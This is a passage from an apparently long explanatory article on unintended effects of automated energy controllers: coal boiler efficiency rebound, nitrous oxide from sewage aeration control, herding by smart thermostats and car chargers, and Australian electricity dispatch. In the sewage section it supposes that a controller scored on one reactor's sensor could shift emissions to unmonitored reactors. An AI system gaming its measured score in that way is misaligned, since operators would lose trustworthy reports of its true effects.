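Unburned carbon fell too, from 0.56% to 0.38% of the ash in the 300 MW test at Langfang. Oxygen in the flue gas fell in most tests and held roughly steady in the rest. If DeepThermal had only cut the air, unburned carbon should have risen. It probably spread the air better among the furnace's inlets, which number 20 to 48 depending on the design. These results suggest that DeepThermal didn't simply trade one pollutant for another, at least among those the team measured.

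The gains were measured in a trial, but the trial was weak. Most tests lasted 60 to 90 minutes and the longest about two hours. The table shows the largest improvement in each test, not the average. Nobody switched back to the old settings to see whether the gain disappeared, so a change in the coal or extra attention from the operators could explain part of it. The Trane trials, by comparison, alternated between controllers for three months. Such short tests also can't reveal corrosion, so any effect on the tubes is inferred from how corrosion happens. Plant owners could check for corrosion by comparing tube thickness at successive maintenance shutdowns.

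The nitrogen oxide readings come from a point before the reactor that removes these gases, not from the chimney. Such reactors typically use ammonia. If a policy let nitrogen oxides rise there, the plant might still meet its legal limit at the chimney by using more ammonia, which the reward doesn't count.

Zhan and colleagues calculate that raising efficiency by half a percentage point saves a 600 MW unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. They put the avoided emissions at hundreds of tons, which looks too low, since burning a ton of coal releases roughly two tons of CO₂. Either figure holds only if the unit generates no more electricity than before.

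### Why an efficient unit may run more

Grid operators generally call on the cheapest available power stations first. A coal unit that burns less fuel per megawatt-hour becomes cheaper to run, so it may run for more hours or stay open for more years. This form of the rebound effect can cancel the fuel saving.

Suppose an upgrade cuts a unit's emissions per megawatt-hour by a fraction $h$ and its output then grows by a fraction $g$. Its total emissions change by the factor $(1-h)(1+g)$, so they rise if

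$$g>\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

In the 300 MW test at Langfang, efficiency rose from 93% to 93.51%, which cuts coal use per unit of heat by about 0.55%. If the unit runs 5,000 hours a year, running it for another 27 or 28 hours would burn all the coal saved. If coal use per unit of heat fell by 4.5%, output would have to grow by 4.7% to do the same.

The effect on the climate also depends on which power stations the extra output replaces. Suppose a 4.5% improvement cuts a coal unit's emissions from 1 to 0.955 tonnes of CO₂ per MWh, the unit's output grows by a fraction $g$, and the extra output replaces electricity that emits $d$ tonnes per MWh. If $d$ is less than 0.955, total emissions rise only if $g>0.045/(0.955-d)$.

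| Electricity replaced | Emissions, $d$ (t/MWh) | Growth in output that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Wind or solar | 0 | 4.7% |
| Efficient gas plant | 0.4 | 8.1% |
| Coal unit without the upgrade | 1.0 | None; emissions always fall |

A plant's own emissions can rise even as national emissions fall. Zhan and colleagues give no annual output for their four plants, so any rebound there is inferred. If officials set a plant's hours without regard to its fuel cost, a small gain in efficiency won't change those hours.

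### The Affordable Clean Energy rule

The most detailed estimates of this effect come from a US regulatory dispute. In 2018 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed replacing the Clean Power Plan, which had let states cut emissions by switching to cleaner power stations, with the Affordable Clean Energy rule. The new rule relied on improving coal plants' heat rate, so that they burned less fuel per kilowatt-hour.

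The final rule (Federal Register, 2019) lists six kinds of equipment for this purpose, including better turbine blades, pumps and variable-speed fans. One kind combines neural networks that adjust combustion with automated systems that blow soot off boiler surfaces, and EPA expected it to improve heat rates by 0.3 to 1.4%. Learned controllers like DeepThermal would fit this category. However, the modeling covers efficiency upgrades in general and has no separate estimate for AI.

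Keyes, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *The Affordable Clean Energy Rule and the Impact of Emissions Rebound*, reanalyzed the results of EPA's simulation of the power sector. The simulation represents nearly 13,000 real and planned generating units as about 1,700 model plants and finds the cheapest way to meet a fixed demand for electricity. The team focused on a case in which every coal plant could improve its heat rate by 4.5% for $50 per kilowatt.

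In that case, coal plants in 2030 emitted 4.5% less per kilowatt-hour than without the rule but generated 4.0% more electricity, so their total emissions fell by only 0.6%. A 4.7% increase in generation would have cancelled the saving. Emissions rose at 93 of the 333 model coal plants (28%), and five more plants were running that would otherwise have closed or stood idle.

Keyes and colleagues then split the national change in CO₂ into parts. The method writes emissions from each fuel as generation multiplied by emissions per unit of generation. If a fuel's emissions go from $C_0$ to $C_1$ and its emissions per unit from $I_0$ to $I_1$, the part due to cleaner generation is

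$$\frac{C_1-C_0}{\ln C_1-\ln C_0}\;\ln\frac{I_1}{I_0}.$$

The fraction is a kind of average of $C_0$ and $C_1$. Coal emissions went from 1,027 to 1,021 million short tons (a short ton is 0.907 tonnes), so the average is about 1,024 million. The logarithm of the ratio of the intensities is −0.046, and multiplying it by the average gives a reduction of about 47 million short tons. The same calculation with coal generation in place of intensity gives an increase of about 41 million short tons.

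Across all fuels, the team found that cleaner generation cut emissions by 47.4 million tons, but the shift toward coal added back 32.4 million, about two-thirds of that reduction. The shift added less than 41 million because the extra coal power replaced some electricity from other fuels. A small rise in total generation added 0.6 million. Overall, national emissions fell by 14.3 million tons, or 0.8%.

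The reduction was also uneven, with CO₂ emissions rising in eighteen states and the District of Columbia. Maryland had the largest percentage increase, 8.7%, because the model had two coal plants running there that would not have run without the rule. Emissions of sulfur dioxide rose in nineteen states and nitrogen oxides in twenty, both of which harm people who live downwind. By 2050, national CO₂ emissions were slightly higher with the rule than without it.

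### EPA's reply

In the final rule, EPA acknowledged that some plants might run more and emit more in total, but its modeling showed that coal plants as a group would emit less. It also argued that the law calls for standards on a plant's emission rate, so a rise in one plant's total did not undermine the rule. The agency called the rebound "small and manageable" and left states free to consider it when they set standards for individual plants.

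Some companies and groups that commented on the proposal argued that the improvements were too small to change the order in which plants run, and that extra output from an upgraded coal plant would mostly replace output from less efficient coal plants. The simulation only partly supports these arguments. Total coal generation grew by 4.0% in the simulation, so the extra output did not replace only coal.

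Four of the researchers filed a court brief as Energy Modelers (2020), supporting the states and groups that had sued EPA. They noted that the final rule's analysis assumed an average improvement of only 1.2%, partly because it left out two of the most effective upgrades. *Carbon Standards Re-Examined* (Lambert, Keyes and colleagues, 2020) added up the increases in the states where emissions rose. All the figures below are simulated for 2030 and compare the rule with no rule.

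| Average improvement | Coal plants emitting more CO₂ | States emitting more CO₂, besides DC | Combined increase in those states (million short tons) | National change in CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (final rule) | 18% | 15 | 2.9 | −0.7% |
| 2% (proposal) | 20% | 16 | 2.1 | −0.7% |
| 4.5% (proposal) | 28% | 18 | 8.5 | −0.8% |

According to the brief, rebound gets worse as efficiency improves. The shares of plants and states fit that claim, but the combined increase is lower at 2% than at 1.2%. The final rule's analysis also used newer market forecasts, so its row isn't strictly comparable with the other two.

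Both sides used the same simulation and largely agreed on its results. They disagreed about whether a rule reduces emissions if it lowers the emission rate at every plant and slightly lowers the overall total, but raises total emissions at a fifth of the plants. An engineer who scores a boiler controller on efficiency faces the same choice, because efficiency is a rate and the effect on the atmosphere depends on total emissions.

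The simulation may understate the rebound, because it holds electricity demand fixed even though cheaper generation could raise demand. Some evidence from real plants supports the rebound mechanism. Linn, Mastrangelo and Burtraw (2014) studied 25 years of data on coal units in *Regulating Greenhouse Gases from Coal Power Plants under the Clean Air Act* and found that coal prices significantly affect how much the units run. Greater efficiency lowers a unit's fuel bill per megawatt-hour, much as cheaper coal would. They concluded that efficiency standards cut emissions less cost-effectively than a tax, because standards lead plants to run more.

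Nobody can compare the projections with what happened, because a federal appeals court struck down the rule in January 2021. The court ruled that EPA had misread the Clean Air Act, according to C2ES's *Existing Power Plants*, and EPA repealed the rule in April 2024 as part of a new one. In March 2025 EPA announced that it was reconsidering the new rule as well, according to its *Power Plant Carbon Dioxide Rule* (2025).

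### Air in a sewage tank

Sewage works remove nitrogen from wastewater with bacteria. Blowers push air through large tanks, where some bacteria use the oxygen to turn ammonium into nitrite and then nitrate. When the oxygen is gone, other bacteria turn the nitrate into harmless nitrogen gas:

$$\mathrm{NH_4^+\to NO_2^-\to NO_3^-}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathrm{NO_3^-\to NO_2^-\to NO\to N_2O\to N_2}.$$

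Blowers usually use the most electricity at a sewage works, so a controller that minimizes energy use will supply as little air as the limits on the treated water allow.

Nitrous oxide (N₂O) is the last compound bacteria make before nitrogen gas, and it escapes if they don't convert it. *Nitrification kinetics, N2O emission, and energy use in intermittently aerated hybrid reactor* explains that the bacteria that consume ammonium also release some N₂O, either when they oxidize the ammonium incompletely or when they use nitrite in place of oxygen. Low oxygen is one of the conditions that affect how much they release. In conventional plants, emissions peak in the zones where oxygen is running out, according to *Microbes and Climate Change*.

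A controller can also use less air by stopping the first reaction at nitrite. Turning ammonium into nitrite takes three-quarters of the oxygen needed to reach nitrate, and bacteria can make nitrogen gas from either. But *Nitrogen Removal over Nitrite by Aeration Control* reports higher nitrous oxide concentrations when reactors removed nitrogen through nitrite. *Successful year-round mainstream partial nitritation anammox* found that nitrous oxide emissions rose and fell mainly with the amount of nitrite. That study used anammox bacteria, which combine ammonium and nitrite into nitrogen gas. Full-scale plants around the world use these bacteria to save energy, and Lin, Ma and Yang (2022), in *Nitrous Oxide Emission from Full-Scale Anammox-Driven Wastewater Treatment Systems*, call nitrous oxide one of the method's remaining drawbacks.

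Reducing aeration can raise nitrous oxide emissions, but switching the air on and off has lowered them in some experiments. Air bubbles carry dissolved nitrous oxide out of the water, and in the reactors that removed nitrogen via nitrite with intermittent air, the gas escaped only while the air was on. The effect depends on when and where a controller cuts the air, so the electricity bill can't show whether emissions rose or fell.

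### How much nitrous oxide cancels a saving

Over a century, a kilogram of nitrous oxide warms the climate about as much as 273 kilograms of CO₂. Suppose a controller saves 100 MWh of blower electricity, and generating each megawatt-hour emits 0.4 tonnes of CO₂. The saving avoids 40 tonnes, and the amount of nitrous oxide that cancels it is

$$\frac{100\ \text{MWh}\times 400\ \text{kg/MWh}}{273}\approx 147\ \text{kg}.$$

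Lin and colleagues use an older warming factor of 298, which lowers the result to 134 kg. The source of the electricity affects the result much more.

| CO₂ from electricity (t/MWh) | CO₂ avoided by saving 100 MWh (t) | Nitrous oxide that cancels it (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 37 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 147 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 293 |

As a grid gets cleaner, saving electricity avoids less CO₂, while each kilogram of nitrous oxide does as much harm as before.

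A small rise in nitrous oxide emissions can cancel the climate benefit of saving electricity at a sewage works. Suppose a large plant receives 1,000 tonnes of nitrogen a year and its blowers use 5,000 MWh. A controller that cuts blower use by 10% saves 500 MWh, or 200 tonnes of CO₂ at 0.4 tonnes per MWh. About 733 kg of nitrous oxide, which contains 466 kg of nitrogen, would offset that saving. The climate benefit therefore disappears if the share of incoming nitrogen that escapes as nitrous oxide rises by about 0.05 percentage points, say from 1.00% to 1.05%. The operator would still pay for 500 MWh less electricity and could easily miss so small a rise.

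Conversely, a controller that prevented 147 kg of nitrous oxide emissions could use up to 100 MWh of extra electricity and still help the climate, but one that minimized only energy use would never use the extra electricity.

### Measurements at working plants

The Avedøre plant in Copenhagen treats wastewater equivalent to that of 350,000 people, and its control system automatically switches aeration on and off. *Time Series Dataset for Modeling and Forecasting of N2O in Wastewater Treatment* (2024) provides nitrous oxide data from the plant for June 2022 to June 2024. The paper lists ammonium, nitrate and oxygen as the readings that determine when the air comes on, but not nitrous oxide.

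These records can show which conditions come before a rise in nitrous oxide, but because they come from ordinary use, they can't isolate the controller's effect. None of the studies in this section compares nitrous oxide before and after a learned controller took over a full-scale plant's air supply. The claim that such a controller would raise emissions is therefore inferred from mechanism, using known biology and measurements from other reactors.

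Newer designs give the controller more freedom to adjust the air supply. *Predictive control of wastewater treatment plants as energy-autonomous water resource recovery facilities* (2025) tests a model-predictive controller that must keep the plant's net energy cost at or below zero while targeting a different class of treated water each month. It adjusts the air in five reactors and the dose of added carbon, which bacteria need to turn nitrate into nitrogen gas. When it targeted the third class, it cut the air to all five reactors, and the treated water contained a lot of nitrogen. Neither an energy limit nor a water-quality target includes gas escaping from a tank's surface.

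A designer could add that gas to the objective. If $E_t$ is the electricity used in a period, in megawatt-hours, and $n_t$ is the nitrous oxide released, in kilograms, the combined climate effect in tonnes of CO₂ is

$$\sum_t\big(0.4\,E_t+0.273\,n_t\big),$$

and the controller would minimize this within the legal limits on ammonium and total nitrogen in the treated water. Suppose a change in the air supply saves 10 MWh but releases 20 kg more nitrous oxide. An objective that counts only electricity favors the change. The combined objective rejects it, because it avoids 4 tonnes of CO₂ and adds the equivalent of about 5.5.

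This requires a good estimate of $n_t$, which is harder to measure than electricity. Emissions vary within a single plant, and Pan, van den Akker and colleagues (2016) studied this variation at a full-scale works in *Unravelling the spatial variation of nitrous oxide emissions*. At Avedøre, most of the sensors behind the dataset are in one of eight reactors. If a controller's score depended on the nitrous oxide reading in that reactor, the controller could improve its score by moving the low-oxygen conditions to the other seven. Staff could detect this by occasionally measuring the gas above the other reactors.

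## Thermostats and car chargers that switch on together

Unlike a coal boiler or a sewage tank, a single thermostat or car charger is too small to cause a side effect on a power grid. Thousands of them can cause one by herding, which means responding to the same clock or price. A charger set to start when electricity is cheap lowers its owner's bill and avoids adding to demand in the busy evening hours. But if every charger in a town starts at the same minute, their combined demand can create a new peak higher than the one they avoided.

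### How a street shares a transformer

A British home can draw up to 23 kW before its main fuse blows, but engineers designed local networks for about 2 kW per home. These figures come from Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022), a report for National Grid ESO, which then operated Britain's electricity system. The lower figure is enough because households use their ovens and showers at different times. A substation serves about 100 homes, so it needs to supply roughly 200 kW rather than 2,300 kW.

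Suppose 30 of those homes each install a 7 kW car charger. Drivers don't all charge at the same time, so planners typically count each charger as about 3.5 kW, or 105 kW for all 30. If software starts them all at once, they draw 210 kW, which is more than the design load of the whole street.

The program for car $i$ has a simple problem to solve:

$$\min_{x_i}\;\sum_t p_t\,x_{i,t}\,\Delta t\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_t x_{i,t}\,\Delta t=E_i,\qquad 0\le x_{i,t}\le 7\ \text{kW}.$$

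Here $x_{i,t}$ is the power the car draws in period $t$, $p_t$ is the price, $\Delta t$ is the length of the period and $E_i$ is the energy the car needs by morning. The street's transformer has to carry

$$\max_t\Big(B_t+\sum_i x_{i,t}\Big),$$

where $B_t$ is everything else the homes use. This quantity appears in no car's objective. A program that controls one car couldn't calculate it anyway, because it doesn't know what the other cars are doing.

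Spreading the load may cost the owners nothing. A typical British electric car uses about 2,500 kWh a year, according to Sygensys, or roughly an hour of charging a day at 7 kW. If 100 such cars have six hours of equally cheap electricity and all start charging at once, they draw 700 kW. If they start at random times over the first five hours, about 20 charge at any moment, drawing around 140 kW in total. A program that always picks the earliest cheap minute therefore makes the peak five times as high without lowering anyone's bill.

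### Heating before dawn in New York

In *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022), Zachary Lee and Max Zhang of Cornell University reported a similar pattern in home heating. They used records from 2,200 New York customers of Ecobee, a thermostat maker that lets customers share their data. Many smart thermostats let a house cool at night and warm it again before people get up. Energy use in these homes rose sharply around 6:05 a.m., an hour before daylight, according to *Smart thermostats could complicate transition from fossil fuels, study finds* (Rives, 2022).

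News reports differ on what the study's main figure, 40%, measures. Rives describes it as the rise in average energy use at that time of day. The trade publication Utility Dive quotes the paper, in which the daily morning peak in the thermostat data is on average 40% higher than in earlier estimates of heating demand. Those estimates had not accounted for automatic cooling at night. By the paper's wording, then, 40% is how much planners may have underestimated the morning peak.

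A heat balance shows how a cooler night can save energy and still produce a peak:

$$P=U\,(T_{\text{in}}-T_{\text{out}})+C\,\frac{dT_{\text{in}}}{dt}.$$

Suppose a house loses 0.2 kW of heat for each degree Celsius of difference with the outdoors, and warming the building by one degree takes 3 kWh. When it is −5°C outside, holding the house at 20°C takes 5 kW of heat. Holding it at 17°C takes 4.4 kW, which saves 0.6 kW. Warming it from 17 to 20°C within an hour takes an average of 13.7 kW, nearly three times the steady rate at 20°C.

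Many heat pumps could not deliver that much heat on a cold morning, so backup resistance heaters, which use more electricity for the same heat, would make up the difference. *Distribution Grids May Be a Barrier To Residential Electrification* (2024), a modeling study of US local networks, found that its estimate of the upgrades needed changed by 31% depending on whether households lower their heating overnight.

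### Default schedules or learning?

Rives attributes the morning peak to the thermostats' algorithms, but neither news report gives evidence that the thermostats had learned to start together. A jump a few minutes after six would be expected if many schedules began at 6:00. Thermostats that learn how quickly their own houses warm up should spread the load a little, because they would start earlier in houses that warm slowly. This explanation is inferred from how the thermostats work. Sygensys expects car chargers to switch on together too, because people like to set round times and most chargers' clocks agree to within a second.

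Many owners leave the factory settings alone. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (Méndez, Meier and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,263 Ecobee thermostats in California over nine years. In the largest group, 63.4% of homes, owners used only the built-in schedule names (Home, Sleep and Away) and apparently never changed the temperatures after installation. The analysis covers names and temperatures but not start times, so it can't show how many of these homes switch at the same minute. Indoor temperatures in this group hardly fell at night, probably because the buildings held their heat, so these homes would need little warming up in the morning. New York's winters are colder, so the California result may not apply there.

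Lee and Zhang observed the timing of heating in homes that shared their data. The effect on the electricity grid is a projection, because few of the region's homes had heat pumps. Zhang told Utility Dive that the problem did not exist yet but would grow as heating became electric. New York's grid operator expects its yearly peak in demand to move from summer to winter in the mid-2030s.

The size of the effect also depends on how common these thermostats are. Rives repeats the study's figure of about 40% of US households, but Utility Dive reports that analysts counted 19.6 million thermostats at the end of 2021, which is closer to 15%. The sample may be unusual as well. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026), which uses data from the same sharing program, notes that the households resemble average ones in measurable ways, though people who volunteer their data may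 be more public-spirited than most.

Zhang considers exact synchronization easy to fix. At Cornell's graduate housing, the heat pumps start after a random delay, which prevents a surge on the local network. The larger problem is a broad rise in demand before sunrise, which gas-fired power stations would have to meet and a delay of a few minutes doesn't help with. Zhang recommends much better insulation for that problem. The study also found that winds were strongest on average when heating demand was highest, so wind farms could supply part of the peak.

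### A charging trial in 96 homes

The best evidence on car chargers comes from Britain. For *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (2025), Samende, Akshaya and colleagues recruited 96 households with electric cars. An aggregator, a company that controls many customers' devices on their behalf, scheduled the charging. This aggregator, ev.energy, moved each car's charging into the cheap hours of the owner's electricity tariff, typically 23:30 to 05:30. The paper describes this as optimization and mentions no learning from data. The aggregator received no information about the load on local networks.

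The homes were scattered around the country, so the team fed their charging records into simulations of two local networks, one with 120 homes and one with 205. The team varied the share of homes with a car from 10% to 80% and kept other electricity use the same.

| Homes with an electric car | Simulated demand at night |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20% | Spread over the cheap hours, with little effect |
| 20 to 30% | A new peak around 01:00, similar to the old evening peak |
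| Above 30% | The new peak is consistently higher than the evening peak |
| Highest levels | The new peak reaches 2.4 to 4 times the evening peak |

The 01:00 peak coincided with the lowest price in the aggregator's schedule. Voltage at the transformer also dipped in the early morning. Placing the cars near or far from the transformer made almost no difference, which suggests that timing caused the peak.

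The trial measured the charging, but the peaks are simulated. This matters most at the highest share of homes simulated, 80%. In the smaller network, that is 96 homes, the same as the number of cars in the trial, so each car could appear once. In the larger network, it is 164 homes, so the team must have reused some records or filled the gap some other way. Reusing a car's record would make the charging look more synchronized than it would really be.

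The range from 2.4 to 4 is also odd. Only the smaller network with its smaller transformer gave 2.4, and every other combination gave 4. A smaller transformer shouldn't greatly change how much power the same homes draw, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 30% threshold was the same in every simulation, but the results suggest that the team tested adoption in steps of ten percentage points, which would have hidden smaller differences.

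### Charging without a schedule

Samende and colleagues compare the night peak with an evening peak that includes no cars, and they don't report what would have happened if the same drivers had plugged in after work and charged at once. By a rough comparison using the planning figures given earlier, 30 cars charging without a schedule on a street of 100 homes would raise the evening peak from 200 to as much as 305 kW. At the same level of adoption, the tariff-following chargers in the simulations only just matched the old evening peak. With 80 cars, unscheduled charging would bring the street to 480 kW, or 2.4 times the old peak, which is the low end of the range in the trial. So following the tariff probably helps a street while electric cars are uncommon and may stop helping as they become the norm.

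National Grid ESO's *Resilient Electric Vehicle Charging* (2022), the second report from the Sygensys-led project, conservatively estimates that smart charging will also save the country around £400 million a year by 2030. It forecasts that without smart charging, cars would need up to 25 GW on a weekday evening in the late 2030s, even with only about one in eight charging at once.

Recent data from Australia and New Zealand show that drivers readily shift their charging to off-peak hours. *Smart EV charging could save Australians $600 a year* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that about 80% of charging on a network of more than 20,000 home chargers takes place off-peak, based on figures from the charger company Evnex. The $600 is Evnex's estimate of what a household would lose by charging only at peak rates, and the company has an obvious interest in the result. The 80% figure is a success in keeping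 cars out of the evening peak, but it doesn't show whether those cars start charging together. That would take figures for every few minutes of the night.

Automation has also worked for thermostats. Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) found in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* that air conditioners ran much less in expensive hours when an Ecobee feature responded to the price automatically. Preheating, which causes the trouble in the Cornell study, could relieve a network if somebody coordinated it. Aschidamini, Castiglio and Resener (2026) simulated a way to do this in *Optimal Coordination of Heat Pump Demand Flexibility and Battery Energy Storage*, using a model-predictive controller that sets the thermostats, batteries and voltage equipment on a local network together.

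### Two percent of the cars

A national grid has a further difficulty, which is speed. Generators have to match demand from second to second, and if demand jumps, the grid's frequency falls until they catch up. Sygensys took forecasts of 12 to 26 million electric cars in Britain in 2035 and asked what would happen if 2% of their chargers switched on at the same moment:

$$0.02\times12{,}000{,}000\times7\ \text{kW}\approx1.7\ \text{GW},\qquad 0.02\times26{,}000{,}000\times7\ \text{kW}\approx3.6\ \text{GW}.$$

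Losing one reactor at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station under construction, would leave a 1.6 GW gap in supply. Even the lower figure would mean a more severe disturbance than the one in August 2019, when more than a million British customers lost power.

The 2% figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Sygensys describes some of its scenarios as extreme cases, and it is developing its own technology to make chargers support the grid, so it benefits if people take the risk seriously. In one measurement it reports from ordinary operation, the grid's frequency shifted abruptly at midnight on December 2, 2021, and again at 00:30, when a popular electric-car tariff switched to its cheap rate. Sygensys warns that the timing does not prove the cause, and the effect was small enough for the grid operator to manage.

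Prices that change every half hour make such steps more likely, whether a charger follows a household tariff or a program responds to wholesale prices. An aggregator can also synchronize chargers by sending one instruction to tens of thousands of cars, and a storm warning could prompt both drivers and programs to charge early.

### A random delay of up to ten minutes

The UK government's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require chargers in Britain, by default, to add a random delay of up to 600 seconds whenever they would start charging or change their power. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely, so the limit could rise to half an hour without anyone visiting the homes.

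The delay applies unless the owner or user has overridden it, another system has already applied an equivalent delay, or the charger is providing a service that helps balance the grid by adjusting demand quickly, which a delay would prevent.

A step of 3.6 GW spread evenly over ten minutes becomes a ramp of 6 MW a second, or 360 MW a minute. That gives generators time to respond, but it is still fast. Sygensys reports that three power links to other countries once changed their flows together, at up to 275 MW a minute, and pushed the frequency just outside its operating limits. The two largest loads below are also from its report. One represents half of the cars that might be charging at a busy time, and the other represents all of them.

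| Load that starts | Ramp over 10 minutes (MW a minute) | Ramp over 30 minutes (MW a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 GW | 170 | 57 |
| 3.6 GW | 360 | 120 |
| 10 GW | 1,000 | 333 |
| 20 GW | 2,000 | 667 |

The delay changes how quickly the load arrives, but not how large it becomes. After ten minutes all 3.6 GW is running. For a street transformer, which can carry a sudden load but may overheat under a long one, the delay does almost nothing. Suppose $N$ cars each draw power $p$ for a time $H$, and their delays are spread evenly up to a maximum $D$. The highest combined load is

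$$\begin{cases}N p & \text{if } D\le H,\\[2pt] N p\,\dfrac{H}{D} & \text{if } D>H.\end{cases}$$

Thirty cars that each charge for an hour still reach a peak of 210 kW if their starts are randomly delayed by up to ten or even thirty minutes. Spreading the starts over five hours would cut the peak to about 42 kW. But drivers would accept a wait of several hours only if the car was sure to be ready by morning, so the chargers need a schedule rather than a short random delay.

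Sygensys lists other weaknesses. The government chose ten minutes based partly on what the grid needs and partly on an estimate of what drivers would put up with. If a driver sets the start time in the car instead of the charger, the delay may not apply. The charger also can't prevent a car from abruptly stopping charging. The regulations allow a charger that loses its internet connection to start charging at once, so a failure at one large aggregator could start thousands of cars charging at the same time.

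One of the rules may even encourage herding. The UK government also requires most new chargers to come with preset charging hours outside the weekday peaks, which it defines as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. Owners can change or remove these hours when they first use the charger. If they keep a preset that begins when the evening peak ends, their cars will start charging at 10 p.m., apart from the random delay, regardless of conditions on the grid. The project's second report recommends that future regulations avoid fixed times.

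Germany had already run into a similar problem with solar panels. A safety rule required panels to shut off if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz, which was sensible when there were few of them. Once they supplied several gigawatts, the rule could have removed more power at once than Europe's fast reserves could replace.

### Capacity bands

Britain's network companies doubt that random delays will be enough. The Energy Networks Association's *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?* calls for a replacement as charging grows, and cites Australia, where the network can signal to a charger how much capacity is currently available. It also warns that many drivers might override their chargers at the same time.

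Samende and colleagues propose that the local network operator deal with aggregators instead of individual chargers. The operator would regularly give each aggregator a capacity limit based on its past demand and on current conditions. Demand between 40 and 70% of that limit would count as ideal, so an aggregator with a 200 kW limit would aim for 80 to 140 kW. The 100 cars in the earlier example would draw 700 kW if they started together, but would just fit within that range if they spread their starts over five hours.

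Three payments would give the aggregator a reason to do this:

- It earns a fixed fee for each kilowatt-hour of demand below its limit.
- It may lose part of its payment if it exceeds the limit, though the operator can waive this when the network isn't congested.
- It earns a further reward in proportion to how much it evens out its demand.

The aggregator would still try to keep its customers' bills low, but the load on the network would now affect its income. This adds network load to the aggregator's objective, as a price on water would add water use to a data center's. Because the operator sets the limits, it can also keep their total within the transformer's capacity, which no aggregator could do alone.

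The paper says the scheme can reduce herding, but it reports no results from trials that used the bands and leaves real-time operation to future work. If the third payment rewards improvement on past behavior, it also gives an aggregator whose cars used to charge at the same time more to gain than one that always spread out their charging.

More signals can also create conflicts. Sygensys reports that a few early users had an aggregator switching their charger on while a home energy system switched it off to protect the main fuse. The charger could turn on and off many times in a row, which slows charging and may wear out the charger's switches.

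### Rules for heat pumps and aggregators

The UK government's draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* would extend the random delay from car chargers to electric heating and home batteries. A consultation on the draft ran until February 5, 2026, and the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero expected to put the regulations before Parliament in the second quarter of the year, according to its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*. A delay would soften the jump in demand when thousands of heat pumps start at six, but pumps that take an hour to warm a house would still run at overlapping times.

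Aggregators will need licenses too. According to the UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme*, the outcome of a separate consultation, companies can apply from March 2027 and must hold a license from March 2028 if Parliament agrees. *Smart Secure Electricity Systems*, from the energy regulator Ofgem, lists grid stability, consumer protection and cybersecurity among the aims.

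The consumer charity Citizens Advice wants the government to apply the lessons about delays and overrides from car chargers, and to explain both clearly to owners. It also asks the government to consider people who need predictable warmth. A car that starts charging at 3 a.m. instead of 1 a.m. is still ready by morning, but a cold bedroom affects the person in it straight away.

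## Automated bidding and forecasting in Australia's electricity market

A few dozen solar farms acting together can disturb a national grid, whereas it would take thousands of car chargers. In Australia, software now handles much of the interaction between solar farms and the grid. It forecasts how much they can generate, bids on their behalf and has sometimes switched them off. The National Electricity Market covers the country's eastern and southern states. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs it, under rules that the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) makes and the Australian Energy Regulator (AER) enforces.

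### Dispatch, negative prices and 50 Hz

Every five minutes, AEMO decides how much each large plant should generate. Owners offer power at prices they choose, and a program finds the cheapest combination that meets demand:

$$\min_{x}\;\sum_i b_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i x_i=D,\qquad 0\le x_i\le A_i.$$

Here $D$ is the demand AEMO expects at the end of the five minutes, $b_i$ is the price plant $i$ asks per megawatt-hour, and $A_i$ is its availability, the most it can produce. The result $x_i$ is the plant's dispatch target, the output it should reach by the end of the interval. The last offer needed to meet demand sets the price for everyone. (The real program also buys reserves, respects the limits of power lines and accepts several prices from each plant.)

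Software has caused problems or concern with each of these quantities. Some solar and wind farms deviated from $x_i$, a forecasting company sent AEMO incorrect values of $A_i$, and bidding programs now change $b_i$ with little human involvement.

Prices can fall below zero when there is more cheap power than anyone needs. Suppose demand is 1,000 MW on a sunny, windy day:

| Plant | Offer ($ per MWh) | Available (MW) | Dispatch target (MW) |
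|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | −60 | 500 | 500 |
| Solar farm | −40 | 400 | 400 |
| Wind farm | −30 | 600 | 100 |
| Gas | 90 | 400 | 0 |

AEMO needs only part of the wind farm's power, so the price is −$30, and every plant pays $30 for each megawatt-hour it generates. The coal plant may accept this because shutting down and restarting would cost more. The wind farm may still make money if it earns a subsidy on its output.

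Supply also has to match demand between these five-minute decisions. A surplus of power speeds up the heavy spinning machines connected to the grid, which raises the frequency above 50 Hz, and a shortage slows them down. If the machines store kinetic energy $E$ and supply exceeds demand by $\Delta P$, the frequency $f$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt}=\frac{f\,\Delta P}{2E}.$$

If $E$ were 80,000 MJ, an illustrative value, a sudden surplus of 100 MW would raise the frequency by about 0.03 Hz a second. If nothing responded, the frequency would pass 50.15 Hz, the top of Australia's normal band, in about five seconds. In practice, many plants adjust their output automatically when the frequency moves. AEMO also pays for regulation reserves, which correct small everyday mismatches, and contingency reserves, which act within seconds or minutes of a sudden loss, such as the failure of a power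 station. A frequency far outside the band can damage machines and cause automatic disconnections.

### Farms that switched off without notice

Australia's rules class large wind and solar farms as "semi-scheduled". When the category began in 2008, there were few of these farms, and regulators expected them to play a minor, passive part in the market. Farms had to stay below a cap in intervals when AEMO set one, as it would for the wind farm in the table. At other times the dispatch target was only a forecast, and a farm could produce less than its target, or nothing, without breaking any rule.

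Some owners used that freedom to avoid negative prices. The AER's issues paper *Semi scheduled generator rule change(s)* (2020) describes wind and solar farms whose output moved well away from forecast when prices were negative. These farms either didn't send AEMO a changed offer, called a rebid, or changed their output before the rebid arrived. According to the AEMC's *Semi-scheduled generator dispatch obligations* (2021), they quickly cut their output to zero, a far larger drop than changes in wind or sun could plausibly explain.

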